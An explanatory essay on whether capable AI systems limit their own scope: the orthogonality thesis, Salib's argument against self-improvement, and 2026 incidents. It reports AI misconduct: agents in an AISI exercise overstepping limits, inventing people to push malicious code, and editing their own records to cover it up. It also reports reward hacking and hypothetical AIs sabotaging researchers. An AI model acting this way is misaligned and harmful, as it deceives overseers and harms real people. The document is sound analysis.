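In a forum discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one participant reported that manual review had confirmed "metagaming" in about 0.01% of a sample of everyday internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Metagaming is, roughly, a model reasoning about how its work will be scored. The rate is far below those in METR's hardest tasks, though reasoning about a score is not the same as cheating to raise it. It seemed to the participant that reinforcement learning aimed at capability gives models a drive towards high scores, and that safety training removes or at least hides this drive until further reinforcement learning brings it back. To this participant, the biggest open question seemed to be how much of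 the drive safety training removes and how much it only hides.

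## Can any level of capability go with any goal?

Bensinger's machine, which knows what its makers want and does something else, illustrates a much more general claim called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that in principle more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles, with possible agents almost anywhere on the graph. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is roughly the same as capability. An extremely intelligent agent could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

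The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system would not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but concedes that it is literally false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

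### Possible, easy or likely?

People use the thesis to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a highly capable agent could exist with almost any goal. A stronger claim is that capable agents are equally hard to build whatever their goals. The strongest is that the training methods developers actually use pair capability with goals more or less arbitrarily.

Bostrom argued only that almost any level of capability can go with almost any goal. He added in a footnote that this does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. By that reasoning, some limits on scope would be easier to build in than others. "Ten paperclips by noon" is about as simple as counting sand, but respect for the neighbour's property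 is part of human-like values.

Armstrong went somewhat further, arguing that if people can build AI systems at or above human level, they can probably build them with an extremely wide range of goals. But he did not claim that training makes goals arbitrary. The team that builds the first such systems will use particular methods and aim at a narrow set of goals. For that team, he thought, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

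### Can reason choose a goal?

The thesis resembles a view of the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) apply this to AI, arguing that a system will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that they are pointless. If Hume was right, nothing the paperclip machine learned about the neighbour could by itself make it care about him.

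Hume's view is controversial, but Bostrom pointed out that his own thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose some beliefs do motivate people on their own. An agent might still have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

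The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will start one. Pressing it fits his aims, but philosophers who hold that reasons depend on what is really valuable would say he ought not to press it. Both descriptions can be correct. The orthogonality thesis is about his skill in finding the button, which he can have whatever he ought to do.

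### One planner with three goals

The thesis is easy to demonstrate for some designs. Armstrong considers an agent that maximises a score supplied by its programmers. It collects data, makes plans and calculates expected results in the same way whatever the score is, so the programmers can replace the score without changing anything else.

Suppose a planner in charge of the paperclip machine has four options and has estimated the chance that each will lead to ten paperclips by noon. If the machine stays idle, a worker may bend the clips by hand. The table gives the expected score of each option under three goals, using invented figures. The second goal is the first with a minus sign. Under the third, the clips count only if nobody touches the neighbour's machine.

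| Option | Chance of ten clips | Make ten clips | Prevent ten clips | Make ten clips without the neighbour's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the firm's machine | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Also take over the neighbour's machine | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Leave the machine idle | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cut the workshop's power | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

If the planner's goal is to make the clips, it takes over the neighbour's machine. If its goal is to prevent them from being made, it cuts the power. If its goal rules out using the neighbour's machine, it uses only the firm's. It makes the same predictions in all three cases. Armstrong describes something similar to the goal of preventing the clips, an "anti-agent" that exists only to frustrate another agent, and notes that vengeful people already behave a little like this.

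Neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't have a separate place where a programmer could swap the goal, so Armstrong uses other arguments for them. He observes that people have had an enormous range of goals, and that a digital copy of a human brain would share the goals of the original. He adds that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A designer could build the same arrangement into one system, with a simple part that measures progress and threatens an intelligent part whose goal is to survive.

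One of his constructions uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Designers could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with any goal. The weaker AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together, they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal.

Armstrong's construction is less decisive than it looks, because someone who believes that every superintelligence ends up with good values would expect an oracle to refuse to help a questioner with bad ones, or to mislead them. But it does show how much that person has to believe, namely that nobody could ever get straight answers from a superintelligence and use them badly.

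Armstrong describes two ways to deny the thesis. One, which he calls "Convergence", is the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. The other, "Incompleteness", is the claim that there are large categories of goals no such superintelligence could have. He thinks Convergence is very unlikely, because it implies that builders who knew about the danger and wanted some other goal would fail however hard they tried. He cites an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

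The claim that capability guarantees restraint needs only Incompleteness, since it allows capable systems to have many different goals as long as none is unlimited. Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against Incompleteness. It still has some force, because the claim implies that every attempt to build a superintelligence that makes as many paperclips as possible would fail.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

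Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but think it is misused in arguments about human extinction. Those arguments combine the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. Escaping human control would require general intelligence, like a person's but greater, and people can reflect on their goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a fixed goal.

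Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who fear such systems expect the program to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a program that can think about things beyond the board, such as banks, can't also question whether winning is worthwhile.

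Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied much as Bensinger had replied to Loosemore. He argued that the program might work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still kill everyone, because its goal concerns only Go. In his view, the program's reasoning about banks and off switches is also instrumental, because it is part of the search for ways to win.

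Häggström is right about this, and one of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general thinks much more broadly than the soldier, but she hasn't asked whether the war is worth winning. Another of their examples helps them more: an adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, and so puts something above winning. But presumably the adult already cared about the child, whereas the Go program has only one goal.

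Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their goals in this way. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in humans, it is unclear why they wouldn't in AI.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. Under that definition, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. However, developers could still build a machine that plans very well but lacks this judgement, whether or not anyone called it intelligent, and it would need only planning skill to take the neighbour's wire. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

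### Could a system think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon also ask what would stop a superintelligence from revising a bad goal on reflection. Häggström answers, as Bostrom had argued, that an agent's present goal gives it a reason to keep that goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, because that is its only standard.

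The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström replied that a machine which did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Häggström concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that machines can have such fixed final goals.

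Even a strict maximiser would change its goal in some situations. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip machine's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI will destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across if the machine refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine obeys. The machine obeys because doing so produces more paperclips. Bostrom gives gentler examples, such as an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it enough to trade.

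*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) rejects a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. Its counterexamples depend on the agent's environment and do not affect a weaker version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment.

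People change their aims without anyone threatening them, so defenders of the thesis need to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. Häggström thinks that people try out different final goals because they don't clearly know what theirs are. Dung (2024) suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. Häggström's explanation is more plausible, but it is a problem for his side if it also applies to language models, which have no clearly written final goal either.

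A system that could revise its goals would not necessarily be more restrained, though, because it could drop a limit as well as adopt one. Armstrong raises a similar problem for anyone who thinks AI systems will end up with goals their makers didn't intend. Those goals might vary much more widely than the intended ones, and he sees no reason to assume they would converge.

Häggström describes a middle possibility, in which a system's goal moves over time towards one of a moderate number of stable end points. Developers would have to find out which end points were acceptable and start the system close enough to an acceptable one. Intelligence would influence the goal, but the outcome would still depend on what the developers did.

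### Would it discover what is right?

Perhaps there is a correct way to act, and any superintelligence would discover it and follow it. Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true for this. The first is moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. The second is a form of cognitivism, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. The third is a form of internalism, on which any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

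Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of them would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

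In the main reply, Dung grants the strongest form of internalism. Internalists usually accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, yet feel no motivation to follow any of it. They deny only that this professor sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong, because a sincere judgement would bring some motivation with it. Internalism likewise allows for a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the superintelligence was not making a sincere moral judgement.

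A defender of the moral view could respond that an agent that fails to grasp what "wrong" really means has a gap in its understanding, and that a superintelligence would have no such gaps. But Bostrom had already suggested that an agent might plan perfectly while lacking a faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. To rule this out, the defender would have to show that good planning depends on that faculty.

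Even with moral insight, a system might not keep to its task, because a very good agent with a small assignment might often have reason to go beyond it. A paperclip machine that discovered moral truth might decide that feeding hungry people was more important than making paperclips, and spend the firm's money on food. Häggström recalls a much more extreme example from Bostrom, in which the true morality requires agents to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would have a strong reason to convert all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure, and human brains would be poorly suited to this.

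### Do goals and intelligence develop together?

Some critics think goals and intelligence are too closely connected in practice for the thesis to matter much. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates the two completely. Evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, removing a system's moral sensitivity might seriously damage its general intelligence.

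Both sides cite famous scientists. Dung mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong lists highly intelligent people who did terrible things, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. These examples don't show much about AI, because the people in them share their biology and much of their upbringing with everybody else.

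Dung replies to Railton that a system could be excellent at moral reasoning and still not care about the conclusions it reaches. This is enough to defend the possibility of a capable agent with bad goals, but Railton never denied that such an agent is possible. His suggestion is about what tends to happen as a system learns.

The argument from evolution probably shows that the goals of evolved minds are far from arbitrary, but it gives less reason to expect those goals to be limited. Animals often survive better by gathering more food or territory than they need today, and AI developers do not have to copy evolution. Dung points out that in reinforcement learning the developers choose the reward separately, and can train a system to excel at almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Bales and colleagues describe a program whose designers wanted it to win a boat race but rewarded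 it for points in the game. It learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely.

Dung leaves open whether the independence of capability and goals extends to very broad abilities. Developers can use almost any reward to train a system that plays one video game well. But perhaps only some rewards can produce a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, in which case broad ability would indirectly restrict a system's goals. Dung is also unsure how far his argument applies beyond reinforcement learning, which matters for language models because they learn a great deal in pre-training.

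Goertzel, who had doubted the "Scary Idea" in 2010, made a related point in 2015. According to Bales and colleagues, he noted that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain the goals of real systems, so their safety will depend on the particular goals they develop. This is a good objection to the claim that training pairs capabilities with goals arbitrarily, but not to the claim that almost any pairing is possible.

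Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares learning human values to learning what faces look like. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but programs that learn from many photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone who writes down human values may forget an essential one, while a system that learns them from examples may get quite close. Grace accepts that this argument would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to have the intended values.

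### What the thesis leaves open

If capability guaranteed restraint, a highly capable agent with an unlimited goal would be impossible. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments give good reason to think such an agent is possible. They therefore count heavily against the strongest reading of "by default", that any sufficiently capable agent would restrict its scope. They do not count against the weaker readings, which are about what developers build and what current training produces.

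The same arguments also allow for a superintelligent agent that wants ten paperclips, made with the firm's own wire and machine, and wants nothing more after noon. Drexler had already used the thesis this way in his translation example. Even if most possible goals have no limits, we could conclude that a capable AI will probably have none only if training picked goals more or less at random. Published text, for example, is rarely gibberish even though most possible strings of letters are, because publishers don't pick strings at random.

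Bostrom uses evidence other than capability to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, people can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a digital copy of a human mind, it might keep some of that person's motives. When neither kind of evidence is available, he relies on instrumental convergence.

Designers also respond to what customers want. Grace imagines a series of thermostats that all aim to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The simplest switches the heating on and off. A more ambitious one controls the windows, and the most ambitious upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire. Grace doubts that buyers would generally want a system near the ambitious end. She notes that employers would often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But this preference,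 like the commercial pressure Drexler described, does little to protect other people, so she still expects buyers to choose systems that are more ambitious than is good for society.

Limits on self-improvement are harder to reconcile with the thesis than limits on money, methods or time. A system can become far more capable and still keep to a budget. But if it wants, as an end in itself, never to become more capable than an average programmer, its goal refers to its own intelligence, and Armstrong excluded goals of that kind. A superintelligence with that goal would have a reason to make itself less capable. A system at any level of capability could instead have the goal of staying exactly as capable as it already is, which would not give it that reason.

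## Would a capable system decline to improve itself?

A system might limit its own growth out of self-interest, even if nobody gave it the goal of staying as it is. Greater capability helps with almost any goal, but only if the improved system still has that goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, based his argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* on this condition. He accepted the standard case that highly capable AI would endanger people, and pointed out that it also applies when the builder is an AI, because an AI system that builds a smarter one can't be sure what the new system will pursue either.

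In his simplest example, a paperclip machine builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel AI begins dismantling the computers the paperclip machine runs on. The paperclip machine tries to disable the steel AI, which then destroys it.

### Why not copy the goal?

Salib argues that if the machine tried giving its successor the same goal, it might only create a competitor. If the machine's score counts only the clips it makes itself, an exact copy of that score will count only the clips the successor makes. The successor could then raise its score by taking its maker's wire.

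The two systems could avoid this by sharing a single score, but a trained system may not pursue the score its developers used in training. It may have learned to pursue something else that accompanied a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

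A machine trained to make paperclips might have come to care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same score, might discover that casting clips is faster and come to care about casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first machine would regard it as a failure because it didn't care about bending metal. The first machine couldn't easily copy its real aims across, because they would be spread across billions of connection strengths that nobody yet knows how to interpret. It would face the same risk if it retrained itself instead of building a separate system.

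Some invented figures show when this risk would matter to a strict maximiser. Let *p* be its chance of reaching its goal unaided, *s* the chance that a successor with the same goal would reach it, and *q* the chance that the successor does have the same goal. If a successor with any other goal would ruin everything, building one pays only when

*q* × *s* > *p*

A system with a 95% chance of making ten paperclips, whose successor would have a 99% chance, should build the successor only if *q*, the probability that the successor shares its goal, is above about 96%. A system with a 1% chance of curing cancer, whose successor would have a 50% chance, should go ahead if *q* is above 2%. The risk that a successor has a different goal therefore restrains a system much more when its task is easy than when it is hard, and extra capability is more useful for the hard task.

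### Which ability comes first?

According to Salib, whether a system would decline to improve itself depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved system might have other goals, and aligning its successors. Aligning here means making successors share the system's own goals rather than people's. The three abilities could appear in six orders.

| Order of appearance | What the system does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
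|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
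| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib expects the third order, because he thinks easier abilities generally appear before harder ones. To see the risk, a system needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same knowledge and great skill in AI research. Aligning a successor looks harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable one with a chosen goal. Human abilities fit this pattern, since most people understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

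The last column gives Salib's answer to anyone who expects a different order. If systems usually learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, as in the last three rows, alignment would have to be easier than making AI more capable. People can already make AI more capable, so they would probably solve alignment soon. If alignment usually came before any awareness of risk, as in the second, fifth and sixth rows, it would have to happen without anyone trying. The orthogonality thesis would then probably be false, and capable systems might all arrive at the same moral principles. Salib considers this safe as long as those principles match human values. He has no similar reassurance about the first order, though he expects even that system to pause at roughly human level.

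From this, he predicted in 2024 that once AI reached roughly human capability, progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

The prediction assumes that a system that can see the risk will act on it. A language model could explain Salib's argument perfectly and still never consider it while improving a training program, much as o3 cheated but could recognise the cheating when METR asked about it. Salib's argument also implies that the restraint is temporary, because a system that learns to align its successors with itself no longer has a reason to wait. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that many safety-minded people at AI companies want to automate alignment research. If Salib is right, a system doing that research for people might also remove the main obstacle to improving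 itself.

### A helper too powerful to control

The economist Gans had already reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), using a formal model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips enters this economy with no power. If it could simply buy power for few enough resources, it would keep buying until it was stronger than every human, then take everything.

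Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. A power-seeking helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would spend everything it could seize on becoming stronger still. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, whereas without the helper it would make at least some. It therefore leaves the helper switched off and gets its resources through voluntary trade.

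The paperclip AI would still switch on research helpers, because they have no power of their own and it can therefore withhold resources from them. The helpers wouldn't build a power-seeking AI either, since it would take their resources too. The model therefore predicts restraint about seizing things but not about research. Salib's system would be more cautious, because it would treat any successor that might outwit it as a threat.

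The paperclip AI might order its helper to stop after handing over whatever it had seized. Gans replies that the helper would keep going because, like Bostrom's recounting AI, it could never be certain that it had finished, and switching itself off would be irreversible. A penalty for continuing could stop the helper, as it stopped the recounting.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, which Salib calls strong. Gans himself says the disaster would return if a single AI could improve itself while keeping its original goal, but he leaves open whether one could.

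### Could an agent prove that its successor is safe?

Some of the people most worried about self-improving AI studied a much stricter form of caution. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that take an action only after proving that it meets some condition, such as being safe. Suppose an agent reasons with a proof system T and wants to hand over to a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. The agent can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs to prove that every action provably safe in T really is safe.

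Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, prevents this. For any statement φ:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system T can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. If T could prove that all its proofs are reliable, that would cover any proof that 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove that its proofs are reliable in general, and the agent can approve only those of its successor's actions that it has already proved safe. The agent would have to do the successor's thinking first, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

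The agent could hand over to a successor with a weaker proof system, because its own system, T, can prove some weaker systems sound. Repeating this would normally produce weaker and weaker reasoners. However, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper adds that such an agent can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. An agent that refused to change for lack of a proof would therefore also lack a proof that it should trust itself unchanged.

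Bill Hibbard doubted that proof would add much certainty. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that an agent relying on proof still has to assume how probable various environments are and how reliable its memory is, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than another agent's statistics. Later work has looked for weaker kinds of trust. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents research on how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Under that approach, the logical obstacles limit self-improvement but don't rule it out.

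Language models don't wait for proofs before acting, so Löb's theorem gives little reason to expect them to decline to improve themselves. The theorem does show that even an ideally careful agent couldn't be completely certain about a successor like itself, and would have to either take some risk or stay as it was.

### Ways to grow without changing goals

A system could run the same program on faster hardware, which should leave its goals alone. Salib concedes that this would be a fairly low-risk improvement, but thinks it might require something like building a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. He adds, following Bostrom, that a much faster mind would face different opportunities and might develop different priorities. The factory is a poor example for a system that already runs in a data centre, because the paperclip machine could use the firm's bank card to rent more processors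 in a few minutes.

It could also run many copies of itself. Salib worries that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. One critic suggested that the system could delete each copy when it finished its assigned job and forbid copies of copies. This would leave little time for goals to drift apart, though some danger would remain. Salib generally responds to such proposals by arguing that safe improvements probably add less capability than risky ones. That may be true, but a long series of safe improvements could still take a system well beyond its assigned scope.

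His argument is also weak for systems with simple, explicit goals. Armstrong's planner, which keeps its score separate from its methods, could adopt a better search method without changing the score. If the score is 1 when ten paperclips exist, whoever made them, the old and new versions have no reason to compete. Aligning a successor with a goal like that could be far easier than aligning one with human values, so people's failure to solve their own alignment problem doesn't show that every AI would fail. Salib's answer works better for systems like language models, whose goals nobody wrote down.

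Some systems might not try to preserve their goals at all. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions whether rationality requires them to. A system indifferent to keeping its goals would lose nothing it cared about by building a successor with different ones. Even if such systems were rare, they would go ahead with self-improvement while more cautious systems waited.

### When a rival may go first

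A cautious system might also improve itself because it expected a rival to do so. Conitzer models this choice for two parties, such as companies or countries. A party that starts a self-improvement process gains a benefit of 1, and both parties suffer an expected damage of *r*.

| Choice | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* each | 1 − *r* each |
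| Only one starts | 1 − *r* for that party, −*r* for the other | 1 − *r* for that party, −*r* for the other |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each |

When the damage adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is 3/4, each party gains 1/4 by starting, but if both start, both finish at −1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. If *r* is 3/2, starting is a mistake because it lowers a party's own result by 1/2.

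The second column applies if either all such processes would end in disaster or none would, so one is as dangerous as two. With *r* at 3/2, a party should hold back if its rival does. If the rival has already started, the party will suffer the damage anyway and might as well collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both parties can do well if each trusts the other to hold back.

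Salib thought AI systems might find it easier than people do to trust each other. They could show each other their code, exact copies could predict each other's behavior, and there would be few systems at first. But as he admits, showing code helps only if the other system can interpret it. His main argument relies on trained goals being too hard to read for a system to copy them safely. The same difficulty would make it hard to check another system's promises, though exact copies would avoid part of this problem.

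People tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. Salib takes this as a further reason for AI systems to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for them to improve themselves quickly. A system that expects people to replace it loses less by taking a chance on a successor, particularly if its goal has no end date.

Salib imagines that a few systems might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code and damage their hardware, which he suggests could save people from building a superintelligence. Those systems would keep to a limit on growth while ignoring the limits on what they may do to others. Their caution would protect their own goals, whatever those were. He also states that AI could still hack, deceive people or control weapons without ever improving itself.

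### Do current models hold back?

In 2024, Salib thought GPT-4 was not yet very good at AI research. By November 2026, Conitzer considered self-improvement plausible and reported that the leading AI companies and several start-ups were pursuing it.

He also ran a small test as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could, from scratch, in its computing environment, and it did so after that single prompt, without detailed instructions. When he then asked it to improve the small model, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success, and seemed to him quite "excited" about the job. It showed no sign of the reluctance that Salib predicts.

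This was one informal trial. The new model was much weaker than the AI that built it, so even a system worried about being replaced would have had no reason to refuse. Because Conitzer had asked for the work, the trial also can't show whether an AI would start improving itself unprompted.

Coding agents that edit their own codebases come closer to self-improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al.) describes methods that grow a tree of modified agents and usually favour the versions with the best scores on programming tests. It reports that a high score is an imperfect guide to how well an agent's later modifications will turn out. In such experiments, the researchers' search procedure selects which agents to develop further, so the results are little evidence of what an agent would choose if it could decline. No published experiment seems to have given a capable model a real chance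 to build a stronger successor and tested whether doubts about the successor's goals make it hold back.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

In the clearest recent case of a model doing less AI research than it could, its developer imposed the limits. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and safeguards, disclosed new limits on requests for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The limits covered work such as building pre-training systems, connecting many computers for training, and designing AI chips. Anthropic also presented them as a way to enforce its existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

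Users wouldn't have known when the limits applied, because the model would simply become less effective. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". According to The Next Web (2026), the critics included safety researchers who usually defend the company, and one research firm said the model was degrading the firm's work on running AI models efficiently.

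Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days and apologised, but kept the restriction. It said it would openly pass requests for help with frontier model training to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic imposed this limit for its own reasons, and nothing indicates that Claude objected to helping with its successors. The limit's stated target was other developers' work, so it didn't generally restrict how far Claude could contribute to Anthropic's own models. Keeping the limit secret would have made Salib's prediction harder to test, because a model secretly made worse at AI research could have seemed to be holding back to protect its goals. With an open switch to Opus 4.8, users at least know that the limit came from Anthropic.

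## Do current systems stay within the limits they are given?

Anthropic enforced its limits on Claude Fable 5 from outside the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents broke limits they were left to follow on their own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools. AISI found nothing outside the bounds of the exercise in 112 runs. In the other 10, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people.

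The 112 uneventful runs matter because they let readers calculate how often the alarming behavior occurred. Few reports of other 2026 incidents include such a count, but some include the agents' written reasoning, which can show whether an agent had noticed a limit before crossing it.

### A security exercise with internet access

AISI tested seven models. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

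| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and none overstepped. A model that oversteps in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of not overstepping in nine, so these results are only weak evidence that the five models stay within their limits.

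The figure for Mythos 5 also needs care because the ten runs affected one another and were not ten independent decisions to overstep. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), even GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

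In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

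AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. It didn't tell them how they could use the internet or that they shouldn't deceive people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The limit the agents broke was therefore partly unwritten, like the paperclip firm's wish that its system leave the neighbours alone.

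It is less clear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed, and in a technical report passage quoted by Willison, it calls the extent of the model's awareness uncertain. The attempted cover-up suggests that the agent expected somebody to object, but it might also have tried to hide what it did if it thought it was playing a part in a fictional exercise.

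Faulty prompts explain some of the behaviour. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of scope. But in other runs, agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be off. These filters run alongside a model and block dangerous activity. Turning them off makes the results a poor guide to what customers will see, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about self-restriction, because a classifier is an outside barrier, much like a sandbox.

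A better reason for caution is that AISI had told the agents to attack things, so they already had permission to do what most jobs forbid and had to work out where that permission ended. A system told to make paperclips would have no such permission. AISI has nevertheless stopped relying on the models' own judgement, and now says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

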